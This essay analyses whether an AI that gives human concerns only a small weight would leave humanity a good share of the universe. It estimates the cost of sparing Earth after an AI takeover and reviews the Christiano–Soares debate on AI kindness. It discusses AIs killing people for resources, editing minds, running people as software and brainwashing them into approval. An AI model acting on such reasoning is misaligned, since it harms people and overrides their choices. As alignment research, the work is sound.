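Someone whose income rises while everyone else's stays the same gains happiness at the rate a + b. If all incomes rise together, the ratio in the second term doesn't change and people gain only at the rate a. If b is large and a is close to zero, extra income makes a person happier mainly when other people's incomes don't rise too.

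For rich countries the data fit this fairly well. When individuals are compared, those with about 2.7 times the income (one unit of log income) score 0.4 points higher on the ladder on average. But Oparina and colleagues find no significant relationship over time between a rich country's income growth and its happiness growth. In low-income countries they find that income raises happiness both between individuals and over time, which suggests that people there still have unmet absolute needs.

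I would not conclude from this that a is zero in rich countries. Eleven years is a short time to measure slow change, and failing to find an effect is weaker than finding evidence that there is none. The moving top of the ladder could also produce the same pattern without any rivalry.

*Income and Well-Being*, a study using Chinese data, separates the two kinds of need in another way. People with higher incomes reported more happiness and life satisfaction and less negative emotion. People in richer counties also reported less negative emotion, but not more happiness or life satisfaction. The study's explanation is that the pain of hunger or cold does not depend on comparison with other people, whereas happiness beyond that point does. This is close to Keynes's distinction, and it suggests that meeting absolute needs is what relieves suffering.

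The millionaires' own expectations also suggest that the amount they want rises with their wealth. Donnelly and colleagues asked those who rated their happiness at 8 or below how much more wealth would bring them to a perfect 10, leaving out people who had said that no increase would make them happier. The most common answer was ten times what they had, and the pattern of answers did not differ by wealth. By that answer, someone with $2 million would need $20 million, and someone with $20 million would need $200 million. These people may be wrong about what would make them happy, but an AI guided by their stated wants would never find an amount that was enough for them.

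### What the very rich turn to

Most people have both self-interested and altruistic preferences. In their Forethought essay on convergence and compromise, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill observe that the benefit of extra resources usually diminishes much faster for self-interested preferences. A person with little money spends it on food and rent. Someone millions of times richer would get almost nothing from more personal consumption, so they could end up using nearly all their resources to do good, even if their wish to do so is weak.

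But the wants that come to dominate need not be altruistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that someone might value 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more shrines to their own image. These wants are linear and don't depend on what anyone else has. Someone else might have a positional want, such as having more galaxy-sized art installations than a competitor.

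Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of a combined yearly income of $800 billion. The income figure assumes that they have total wealth of around $16 trillion. Forethought extrapolates the giving figure, $50 billion, from the estimated $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, and Forethought assumes that they give in proportion.

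The 6% is a share of income, most of which billionaires probably reinvest. Forethought estimates that giving is perhaps 20% to 50% of what they spend. If that is right, they spend between $100 billion and $250 billion a year, including between $50 billion and $200 billion on themselves. Their personal spending is then at most a quarter of their income and little more than 1% of their wealth. Personal consumption seems to satiate, or at least to lag far behind wealth, even at today's levels of wealth.

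Billionaires mostly keep the money they don't spend, which is less reassuring because unspent wealth can still provide rank, security and control over companies. The rich also don't seem to give away a larger share as their fortunes grow. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* says giving by the wealthy stayed at around 1% or 1.5% a year through two earlier waves of wealth concentration, despite very public efforts to raise it.

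People disagree about how far to extrapolate from such behavior. Barnett (2023), in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, predicts that people with obedient AIs will use them mainly to increase their own consumption. He points out that the median American household devotes only 3.1% of its spending to gifts and charity. One commenter asks what selfish consumption would look like a million years from now. The commenter expects selfish desires to be fairly easy to satiate once everyone is much richer, so that moral values that scale with resources would dominate, but adds that this might be a failure of imagination.

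Barnett replies that it is very unclear whether selfish preferences can be satiated in any meaningful way. He argues that people today are much richer than their ancestors but don't obviously give away a larger fraction of their income. The reader also suggests that military conflict, costly signaling and races could use up the resources before anyone consumes them. Barnett considers this unlikely because competition has not had that effect in the past.

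Barnett's evidence seems weaker than it looks. The enrichment he describes is tiny compared with what the reader has in mind, and the share people give to charity doesn't measure whether their own wants have satiated. Someone who has everything they want might save the rest or leave it to their children. The reader offers an intuition about what people could possibly want, but the copies and shrines show how such intuitions can fail.

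The disagreement matters somewhat less for a reweighted AI than for people spending their own money. A person who would like a second galaxy and never gets it has an unmet want, but not in the way a hungry person does.

### Sorting the wants

The table applies the three tests to wants that most people share. The entries are judgments, and a few are based on little more than common sense.

| Want | What would be enough | Depends on having more than others? | Does technology raise the ceiling? | Verdict |
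|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | A varied diet that a body can use | Hardly | A little, through quality | Satiable |
| Safety | A very low yearly risk of harm | Only if other people are the threat | Somewhat, as smaller risks become avoidable | Satiable |
| Health | Freedom from disease and disability | No | Yes, until medicine can cure everything | Satiable, at a level nobody has reached |
| A home | Space, comfort and privacy | Size and address, often | Yes | Mostly satiable |
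| Company | Time with people one loves | No | Little | Limited by time more than by resources |
| Freedom | Control over one's own life | Not for private choices | Yes, as more becomes possible | Doubtful |
| Status | No fixed amount | Yes | Yes, with new things to compare | Insatiable, but mostly positional |
| Long life | No obvious number of years | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Legacy | Children who do well; for some people, much more | Sometimes | Yes | Doubtful |

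It is unclear whether limited resources can satisfy the want for a long life. A person needs about the same upkeep every year, so for someone who values every extra year equally, value rises linearly with resources, though each person's upkeep is small. Many people might be satisfied with a few centuries, but nobody has lived long enough to find out.

Some wants for companionship can't be satisfied by spending more, such as the want to be loved by a particular person. The least happy people in Killingsworth's data may be unhappy for such reasons. These wants would not use up the surplus, but some would remain unmet whatever weights the AI had, so not every unmet want should be counted as a loss from reweighting.

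A home can also be hard to replace. Forethought notes that some groups may care about our own solar system more than about distant galaxies. Someone who wants to keep living in the valley where they grew up wants very little, but an AI could not make up for its loss with a better valley elsewhere.

The desire for freedom includes wanting to choose one's work, friends and beliefs, which takes few resources, and wanting a say in what happens to the rest of the universe. An AI that decides how to use the surplus takes away that say, whatever else it provides, so no allotment of resources would satisfy someone who wants humanity to govern its own future.

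Status is similar. Rivalry between people cancels out, as with the ten neighbors, but people could also compare themselves with the AI. If many people want humanity to be the most important thing in its part of the universe, a thousandth or a trillionth of the resources would not satisfy that want, however comfortable they were. It's hard to say how many would feel this strongly, but most people today seem able to live contentedly without being near the top.

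Children may be the hardest case, because each family's wants look modest. If every couple had just three children, each generation would be one and a half times the size of the last. After a hundred generations, or about 3,000 years, the population would have grown by a factor of 4 × 10¹⁷. Any fixed allotment of resources would run out, and doubling it would delay that by only about 50 years. Families in rich countries have become much smaller over the past two centuries, so this growth may never happen. But if even a small group kept wanting large families and passed the wish on, its descendants would eventually make up most of the population.

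## Estimating what it would cost an AI to leave humanity its share

An AI that leaves people their share gives up some sunlight, some matter and some time. The sunlight and matter are almost nothing compared with everything it could reach. The delay is a far larger loss, though still very small, and it largely determines how small the AI's weight on human concerns could be and still protect people.

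### Sunlight and matter

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible would probably surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Earth would go dark and freeze unless the AI left a gap. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, calculates that leaving the gap would mean giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, the share that Earth intercepts. Earth's radius is about 6.4 million meters and the Sun is 150 billion meters away, so Earth's disc covers (6.4 × 10⁶ / 1.5 × 10¹¹)² / 4 of a sphere around the Sun at that distance.

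Keeping people alive without the rest of the biosphere would take much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive together needs about 800 gigawatts, less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. People need this energy as food, but even if only 1% of the power ended up as food, 80 terawatts would be enough, which is several times what humanity uses now.

The gap is harder to leave than Yudkowsky's figure suggests, because Earth moves. Collectors that can't steer would have to stay clear of every line between the Sun and Earth over a whole year. If the Sun were a point, they would have to leave a gap in the shape of a ring, as wide as Earth looks from the Sun. The ring would take up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, or roughly 100,000 times the area of the single gap. If the collectors could move aside as the line passed, the sunlight given up would fall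 back toward Yudkowsky's figure.

Because of the Sun's width, collectors close to it would have to leave a larger share of their sphere open. At Mercury's distance, a ring-shaped gap that kept the whole solar disc visible from Earth all year would take up about 0.7% of the sphere. A second set of collectors farther out could catch most of the light that passed through the gap and missed Earth.

Even 0.7% is a small part of one star's output. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) estimates that the region we could still affect, traveling at up to the speed of light, holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars is a thousandth of that, matching the result of Ord's method for spacecraft limited to a tenth of the speed of light. If we take 10²² stars as a middle value, the Sun is about 10⁻²² of the total. Earth has about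 three millionths of the Sun's mass, so leaving the planet unmined would give up an even smaller share.

An AI that wanted the entire Solar System could move people instead. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) estimates that sending ten billion people to another star at a tenth of the speed of light would take 10³¹ joules, in spacecraft with ten times the mass per person of the International Space Station. The Sun puts out that much energy in about seven hours. Keeping Earth habitable where it is would take 5.4 × 10³⁴ joules over ten billion years, or a little more than four years of the Sun's output. But work on making the destination habitable would have to start millennia before anyone arrived, and an AI that waited for it would lose far more than the energy needed for the trip.

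### What a year of delay costs

The longer an AI waits, the fewer galaxies it can reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so each year some galaxies move so far away that nothing sent from Earth could ever reach them.

Christiano (2013), in *Astronomical waste*, used only the age of the universe to estimate the loss. If the universe has lasted at least ten billion years, its accessible value is unlikely to be falling by more than about one part in ten billion a year. A more direct calculation uses Ord's figures, in which the affectable region has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years that shrinks by about one light-year each year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the fraction of volume lost each year is three times the fraction of radius lost, or 3 parts in 16.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year.

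Christiano's upper bound was therefore about half the newer estimate, which is close for an argument that used almost no cosmology. The proportion lost per year is nearly the same for spacecraft as slow as about 2% of the speed of light.

Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits. This matters if starlight is the only energy it can use, but stars give off less than 0.1% of their mass as light over their lifetimes. Ord notes that dropping matter into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. If an AI could use a process like that, the lost starlight would make little difference to it.

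Ord's calculation assumes that dark energy, which drives the universe's accelerating expansion, has a constant density. That assumption looks weaker than it did in 2021. *Beyond $j=1$* (2026) reports that recent observations disfavor constant dark energy at roughly three to four standard deviations, compared with a model in which its density changes over time. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) reports compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying. One model fitted in that paper favors a future in which the universe may eventually collapse.

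If the expansion of the universe gradually stopped accelerating, galaxies would stop slipping out of reach and an AI would lose less by waiting. If the universe were going to collapse, waiting would use up part of a limited future, but with tens of billions of years left, a year would be a tiny fraction of it. Christiano's argument is rough, but it doesn't depend on which of these models is right.

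### How long the AI would have to wait

In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable enough for humans to survive would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. He thinks the byproducts of very rapid industrial growth, which could wreck the climate, are a much more important threat than the loss of sunlight. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates that the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year.

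Giving up a planet would delay an AI only a little, because an exponentially growing economy can make up for a smaller start in a few doublings. If sparing Earth left the AI with a tenth of the industry it would otherwise have, it would need 3.3 doublings to catch up. That would take a month if its industry doubled every nine days, and more than three years if it doubled once a year. People who expect AI to develop extremely fast should therefore expect a shorter delay. Christiano suggests hours or days on such views.

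At Ord's rate, a month's delay shrinks the reachable universe by one part in 60 billion (1.7 × 10⁻¹¹), or about a quarter of a galaxy. Christiano separately guesses that an AI could get between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing people. Those gains equal the losses from delays of about two days and five years. A month falls within that range, so his two guesses are consistent.

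### Adding up the costs

Losing sunlight also leaves the AI with less power, so it takes longer to launch its spacecraft. We assume the launch needs ten years of the Sun's full output, an invented figure that lets us put all the losses on one scale. For the table, we also assume 10²² reachable stars and count the Sun as an average one.

| What the AI gives up | Share of all starlight lost for good | Delay | Cost of the delay, as a share of reachable resources |
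|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sunlight that reaches Earth | 5 × 10⁻³² | 0.14 seconds | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| A clear ring, with collectors near Earth's distance from the Sun | 4 × 10⁻²⁷ | 3.5 hours | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| A clear ring, with collectors at Mercury's distance | 7 × 10⁻²⁵ | 26 days | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| The fastest possible industrial growth on Earth | Not applicable | 1 month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

If the collectors can steer, almost all of the AI's loss comes from slower industry. The only arrangement of sunlight that causes a loss nearly as large is the wide ring at Mercury's distance, and an AI could avoid most of that loss with better engineering. In every row, the AI loses trillions of times more from the delay than from the light itself.

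Once its spacecraft had left, giving up the whole Sun forever would set an AI back as much as a 16-microsecond delay. Leaving humanity ten billion stars, more than one for each person, would be equivalent to a two-day delay, and leaving an entire average galaxy would be equivalent to a three-month delay. So an AI willing to make the sacrifice needed for people to survive could make them extremely rich with a similar sacrifice. But waiting a thousand years for a new planet to become habitable would lose the AI 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the stars it could reach, 12,000 times as much as a one-month delay.

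### Comparing the price with the cut-off weight

In the earlier examples, c, the scale on which human concerns satiate, is a trillionth of all resources, or ten billion stars. If people could do well with the Sun alone, c would be about 10⁻²², and so would the cut-off weight, provided that sparing them caused no delay.

A month's delay is a fixed loss of the kind considered earlier. It raises the cut-off by a factor of 170 billion, to 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of what the rival could achieve with everything, which is still a very small fraction.

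The delay also makes the outcome closer to all or nothing. An AI just below the new cut-off gives people nothing, while one just above it has already accepted nearly the full loss and would leave only about six parts in a trillion of their concerns unmet. The intermediate cases from the earlier table, where people had 10% or 50% of their concerns unmet, mostly disappear.

They could return if the AI can keep people alive with fewer resources. Redwood Research points out that an AI with only a slight wish to preserve humanity might boil the oceans and house people in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software. It estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, that keeping people only as software might take about a trillionth, and that shelters would fall somewhere in between.

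Suppose shelters delay the AI by only two days, a loss of a trillionth, and satisfy 90% of human concerns. An AI that values satisfying people completely at 10⁻¹⁰ would then choose the shelters. Preserving Earth as well would add 10⁻¹¹ in value but lose another 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, so the AI's weight on satisfying people would have to rise to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ before it left the oceans alone. For people whose happiness depends on a particular valley or coast, a small difference in the AI's weights could therefore determine whether they keep their home or only survive.

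Leaving humanity its share could mean a much larger loss for an impatient AI. An AI that valued each year 1% less than the one before would lose about 0.08% of everything it cared about by waiting a month, roughly 50 million times the loss from receding galaxies. It would also care little about distant galaxies, so the resources that mattered to it would be much nearer Earth, and people's share would be a larger fraction of them.

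Redwood Research gives a milder example, in which a month's delay reduces the value an AI gets by more than one part in a million. An AI would need only a slight preference for the near future to reach that level, such as caring half as much about what happens 58,000 years later. Redwood Research adds that most kinds of impatience would make an AI less interested in taking over and more willing to make deals with people.

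### A low price is no reason to pay

Yudkowsky compares an AI that has captured the Sun's output to Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, whose wealth he puts at $170 billion. The sunlight Earth needs is about the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of Arnault's fortune. Nobody expects Arnault to give them $77 just because he can easily afford it.

He is responding to people who favor faster AI development and say that superintelligent AIs will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. The comparison shows why this does not follow, since being able to afford something easily doesn't make anyone want it. There are also far more than two billion things that cost $77, so even someone who gave money away at random would run out before reaching most of them.

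Trade would not secure people's share of the sunlight if an AI could produce more of what it wanted by using that sunlight itself. Under comparative advantage, a standard result in economics, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that this result assumes both countries go on existing. Horses could still work after the car arrived, but it was not profitable to keep all of them alive for that work.

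Soares makes a related point in *But why would the AI kill us?*. An AI with the Sun's energy could also take the much smaller amount in Earth's living things, and an indifferent AI would do so if collecting it yielded more energy than it used.

Burning the biosphere would add only a tiny amount of energy for an AI that already had the Sun. Soares recalls, without rechecking, that burning a square meter of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. If so, the whole biosphere holds less energy than the Sun gives off in half a millisecond. The energy might be more useful to an AI with few collectors in space, since it could speed up the AI's first steps. Christiano considers even that benefit negligible compared with the delay from keeping Earth livable.

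An AI that cares nothing about people would take humanity's share for any gain, however small. Soares's and Yudkowsky's arguments both seem correct about such an AI.

### An AI that does want people to live

A reweighted AI cares about people by assumption, so it matters how much the AI would give up by leaving humanity its share. Yudkowsky says that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, and that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. A reweighted AI does want to leave humanity its share, and will do so if it wants that more than whatever else it could do with the same resources.

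Yudkowsky then asks why, if an AI cared, the Solar System would need to be large at all, since a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth could keep everyone alive. That is a good reply to someone who relies on size alone. But an AI that cares only slightly may be willing to give up a little to spare people and unwilling to give up a lot, so their survival can depend on how much it would lose. For an AI that could reach 20 billion galaxies, a month's delay is proportionally like Arnault losing about $2.80 of his fortune.

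The comparison with a rich person is misleading in one way, because Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but an AI with a linear rival value would miss its last $77 as much as its first. The same problem affects Christiano's observation that humanity would spend more than a trillionth of its resources, about $100 a year in total, on many minor goals, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that most people doubt exist. On that scale, the month's delay would cost about $1,700 a year. People probably would pay that to save a civilization they cared about slightly, but partly because $1,700 means so little to humanity.

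To an AI that counts lives, a month's delay in settling space can look like an extremely large loss. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, assumes that each star could support ten billion people and estimates that every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. A month's delay loses about 2.6 × 10¹⁹, or more than three billion for each person alive today, so an AI that gave existing and potential people equal weight would not wait.

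Bostrom uses the same numbers to argue that anyone who wants as many happy lives as possible should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point. But this argument applies only while the future is still at risk, so it gives an AI that already has secure control no reason to spare people, apart from any danger they pose.

Delay also offers a way to estimate, without first choosing units for the weights, how much reweighting people could survive. Suppose humanity could begin settling the universe immediately, but only by killing everyone alive and letting others take their place. How long would people wait to avoid this? The loss from a delay is nearly proportional to its length, at least up to tens of millions of years. So if people would wait up to a year and an AI needs to wait only a month, the AI could give existing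 people a twelfth of the weight humans give them, relative to what it could do with distant galaxies, and still be just willing to spare them.

If people were willing to wait a thousand years, they could survive a 12,000-fold reweighting. If they were willing to wait ten million years, which would lose them about 0.2% of the reachable galaxies, they could survive a 120-million-fold one. Most people would presumably wait much longer than a year. How much longer might depend on whether they pictured the lost galaxies as empty space or as homes for trillions of happy people.

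## Checking whether a small weight on human concerns is the right kind of caring

An AI could accept a month's delay for people's sake and still give them lives they would hate. The calculations so far ruled this out by assuming that the AI's version of human concerns matches what people want, and that the rest of its objective competes with those concerns only for resources.

Christiano and Soares argued over the first assumption in a long online exchange in 2023. They set aside AIs that want to harm people and asked whether other AIs would care about people at all, and if so, in what way.

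### Christiano's case for slight kindness

Christiano uses "kindness" narrowly to mean caring, at least a little, whether the weaker agents that happen to exist get what they want. An agent's degree of kindness is roughly the share of its resources it would spend on this. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on this. People care a little whether actual cows get what cows want, and they kill cows for some real benefit, not an arbitrarily small one.

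An AI that killed everyone just to use their atoms would have to be far less kind than that. Christiano thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are about 90% confident that AIs will have less than a trillionth of kindness, a million times less than people have. He finds this confidence strange because humans, the only example of a smart mind so far, easily exceed that level.

He also expects messy minds to contain some kindness by chance. If an AI had a thousand independent preferences, each with a one in a thousand chance of being kind in this sense, the chance that at least one was kind would be 63%. If either all the preferences were kind or none were, that chance would be only one in a thousand, so the argument is stronger the more independent the preferences are.

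Selection would do little to remove such a preference, because an agent that spends a trillionth of its resources on others is hardly at a disadvantage. But Christiano accepts that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability.

One objection is that people focus on kindness because humans happen to be kind, and then assume it is common among minds, much as a species that loved art might expect its AIs to love art. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI will spare it, even if the species isn't kind itself, so people's reason for asking the question isn't peculiar to humans.

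Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human history that made people kind, such as their need to trade favors and their use of empathy to predict each other. Christiano thinks a list like this counts against the idea that kindness is rare. If ten separate things each made humans somewhat kinder, other minds probably have their own sources of kindness. For AIs, these could include training to imitate people who are known to be kind, in settings where being kind to humans is useful.

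*Niceness is unnatural*, an earlier essay on the other side of the dispute, argues instead from the same sort of history that human niceness is full of particular details, and that a very different mind that filled in those details in its own way would probably end up far from anything people would call nice. Both arguments could be right, because many routes may lead to some concern for weaker agents but few of them to the kind people would want.

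### Soares's reply

Soares sees a decent chance that people now alive would enjoy their future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling people's preferences in precisely the right way. But he doubts that the AI would do it in the right way.

There are many ways to satisfy a weak agent's preferences, and many of them would ruin the agent. An AI might grant people wishes that only the most careful people could use without destroying themselves. It might have to decide whether a baby should grow up, though no baby has asked to. It could go by what people say they want, what their behavior reveals, or what they would want after long reflection. A superintelligent AI could work out which of these standards people would endorse, but it would also have to care what they would choose.

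Soares also doubts that humans, the one example of a kind mind, are kind in the sense Christiano needs. He guesses that if people met a young alien civilization, they would teach the aliens the meaning of friendship rather than simply fulfill their desires. He thinks people care about weaker agents but also want to influence what those agents become.

Third, Soares says that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could instead satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn about friendship too. Similarly, an AI may never spend even a trillionth of its resources on what people want if it could spend that trillionth on something similar that it likes slightly better.

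An AI can give people enough weight to clear the cut-off and still prefer a modified version of them. Suppose it values people as they are at a billionth of everything it could achieve, and values the modified version 1% more. Either is worth far more to it than what it would lose from a month's delay, so it would accept that delay to get either one. If it can have only one, it picks the modified version, however many resources it has.

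Another participant in the exchange thought that kindness toward existing creatures might not survive an AI's growing understanding. People once cared about the gods in the sky, and most of those who stopped didn't feel they had given up any of their values. A superintelligent AI might come to see "what humans want" as an equally confused idea. But the same reasoning applies to people. It would imply that humans, after enough reflection, would no longer mind replacing everyone alive with something better, which seems implausible for most of them.

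### Asking people first

Christiano answers that people who want to help others usually ask them. If the creatures they are trying to help strongly dislike the plan, ordinary people try a different one. Some utilitarians might "help" in ways that most people would consider as bad as murder, but he sees this as an unusual feature of utilitarians. Finding out that people don't want to die doesn't require a full theory of what they would want after ideal reflection.

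One reader of the exchange suggests that an agent afraid of ruining the aliens it meets could take the even simpler precaution of leaving them alone. Under the earlier estimates, leaving people alone would delay an AI only a short time. People would still have the problems they cause themselves, but the AI would not add any.

Soares replies that he worries less about help people would refuse than about people agreeing to every step and ending up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and some might commit to them permanently if they had the power. An AI could also offer one small improvement after another. If 1% of the people still refusing changed their minds each year, more than 99% would have accepted within 500 years. Many of them might be glad they did, but the AI would have greatly influenced which changes they considered.

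Asking also becomes harder when those being helped can't understand the options. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and tests different safeguards. If the humans may only take actions that ants can recognize, they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies die. If they treat the anthill as sacred, they defend it across the galaxy but never let the ants settle another planet in a slightly different hill. If they try to work out what the ants would want if they had human understanding, they need a council to interpret the evidence, and its members disagree.

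The ant analogy is harsher than the human case in one respect, because people can discuss and refuse proposals, and an AI could probably explain much more to them than they could explain to an ant. "Please don't kill us" is also easy to understand at any level of intelligence. So asking people first seems to protect them well against death, but much less well against slow changes that they find agreeable.

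By the end of the exchange, Soares gave somewhat more credence to the idea that an AI with arbitrary goals would warp existing people in some direction it preferred rather than kill them. He said Christiano's argument plausibly supported this to a threshold of at least one in a thousand. He remained much more skeptical that an AI would do right by people in an intuitively reasonable way.

Christiano's argument therefore supports human survival better than it supports a good life for humans. This is not a failure on his part, since he was mostly arguing against the claim that indifferent AIs would kill everyone. But the optimistic claim about reweighted AIs is that people would do well, which requires the AI's concern to take roughly the form people would choose.

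### Partial loading is different from low weighting

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in 2025, warning on the If Anyone Builds It website against treating alignment as a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. It could be acting nicely for many different reasons, some of which would lead to terrible results once it had more options.

They then suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI picks up "free people getting what they want" as one of its billions of preferences, and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. This is almost exactly what the optimist hopes for. Their examples of how it could still go badly include the following.

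- The AI keeps people apart so they can't kill each other and gives each a limited supply of wishes, which most of them use to wreck their minds or lives.
- It fulfills people's wishes for spite and vengeance as readily as their wishes for love.
- It holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts nearly all animals equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.
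- It turns people into software and leaves them alone, and the first to master the new environment become dictators for as long as the computers run.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect a real AI would never get even this close. The examples are still useful because they show what a low weight can't fix.

The earlier formula for how an AI divides its resources holds for any component of the same shape, whatever that component values. With the numbers used before, an AI with a weight of a thousandth on nematode paradise would meet all but a billionth of that goal. People would get nothing, and raising the weight to 1 would benefit only the nematodes.

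So the examples challenge the premise that the AI has human values with different weights, not the arithmetic based on it. Stipulating that the AI has every human value already rules out the nematodes, so the examples are no objection to what follows from that stipulation. But they are a serious objection to concluding from an AI's kind behavior that it must have human values at some weight.

The likelihood of the premise depends partly on how an AI would acquire human values. If developers had to instill each value separately, they would probably miss one. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an alternative in which the AI has a goal defined by what people are trying to do, or would try to do if they were wiser. Developers would then have far fewer things to get right, although the AI would still need the right concepts of "people" and "trying." Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity could solve this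 problem in principle, but not with today's AI training methods.

### When components compete over the same people

Even an AI with every human value can go wrong if some of its values favor a different kind of person. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to conservation. People who sincerely want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or give anesthetic to animals that parasites are eating alive, because they also dislike suffering.

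Consider an AI that values human contentment with weight w and otherwise wants as much efficient computation as it can get, a value that grows linearly with resources. Suppose people who live as they choose on Earth are 80% as content as possible, and the AI could raise this to 99% by editing their minds. Whether or not it edits their minds, keeping Earth livable for them delays the AI by a month, which loses 17 trillionths of everything it could achieve. If it runs people as software instead, it loses only one trillionth, in line with Redwood Research's estimate. The table shows what each arrangement is worth to the AI, in trillionths of the maximum value of computation.

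| Arrangement | Contentment | Loss of computation | Net value at w = 10⁻¹¹ | Net value at w = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody survives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People on Earth, living as they choose | 80% | 17 | −9 | 783 |
| Edited people on Earth | 99% | 17 | −7.1 | 973 |
| People as software, unedited | 80% | 1 | 7 | 799 |
| People as software, edited | 99% | 1 | 8.9 | 989 |

The AI prefers edited software at both weights, and would at any weight above about a trillionth, because the software provides more contentment than life on Earth and uses fewer resources. A higher weight on contentment gives the AI a stronger reason to edit people, so it doesn't help them in this case.

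This AI lacks something people value, which is living as they choose. Suppose we add it as a component with weight u, and count it as satisfied only if people stay on Earth unedited. The AI then leaves them alone if

0.80w + u − 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ > 0.99w − 10⁻¹², which simplifies to u > 0.19w + 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹

Suppose the human weights are w = u = 1, so that people value each component as much as the maximum value that computation could provide. If the AI cuts both weights by the same factor, people can keep their lives on Earth until that factor reaches about 50 billion. If it cuts the weight on living as they choose but not the weight on contentment, a factor of six is enough for it to turn them into edited software.

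The exact factors depend on invented numbers, but the asymmetry should be fairly general. Contentment and freedom conflict here over what people will be like, and extra matter or energy can't make the same person both edited and unedited. The earlier calculations left out this kind of conflict because they treated human concerns as separate uses of a shared pool of resources. The "reweighting" in the optimistic argument is much safer when it shrinks all human concerns by the same factor than when it changes their proportions.

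A more abstract result points to the same conclusion. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an account of work at Dovetail Research, considers AIs whose objectives rise with every attribute that people value but trade those attributes off differently than people do. Dovetail proves that for each outcome in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse, some objective of this kind ranks that outcome above everything else that is feasible. In one example, an AI that buys ingredients for a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With unlucky trade-offs, it serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

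Dovetail shows only that such objectives exist, and notes that this doesn't make them likely. Its setup also shows a benefit of including every component. If two arrangements are equally good in every other way, an AI that gives freedom any positive weight picks the one in which people are freer, while an AI that lacks the component is indifferent between them.

Interactions also weaken Christiano's argument from messy preferences. A mind with many small preferences is more likely to have a kind one, but also more likely to have a wish to make people more law-abiding, more beautiful or more grateful. Such wishes would take just as few resources to fulfill. An AI with a kind preference and twenty others about what people should be like would have plenty of resources for all of them, but they would all apply to the same people.

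### The cheapest thing that counts

An optimizer looks for the arrangement that uses the fewest resources and still counts under its objective as satisfying a component. If the AI's standard is looser than people's own, it will usually find an arrangement that uses fewer resources than the one they had in mind. The saving may be tiny, but an AI with a linear rival value gains from putting even a tiny amount toward that value.

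An AI can satisfy a satiable preference about humans with few resources, but the result may be a poor substitute for what people want. Suppose an AI wants humanity not to die out. Ten thousand people in a shelter might be enough to keep the species going, and they would need 800,000 times less food than everyone alive today. If the AI kept those people alive and let everyone else die, it would fully satisfy its preference. Because the preference is satiable, it would then give the AI no reason to do better.

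An AI could also take a shortcut by changing people's feelings directly. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers using human social instincts as a model for an AI's motivations, and distinguishes two drives. One is pleasure at other people's happiness. An AI with only this drive might strap everyone to tables with heroin drips, or replace them with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The other is the wish for other people's approval, which in humans supports honesty and respect for what others want. But a very powerful AI that pursued approval as a goal might brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so they could adore it more.

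According to the essay, the approval drive still offers some hope. A person can take pride in being honest without aiming at any result, and can even be guided by how they would look to a cartoon character, who can't be brainwashed because the character doesn't exist. But the essay leaves open whether this sort of pride would last in an AI that no one could ever catch or shame.

Sometimes the easiest way to get more of a component is to create the problem it responds to. In another of Conitzer's scenarios, humans feel deep satisfaction when they kill an anteater near an ant colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them right beside the colonies, and kill them there. Some anteaters eat many ants first, which makes the humans genuinely sad. The ants would prefer to have no human helpers at all, but they can't grasp what an anteater farm is.

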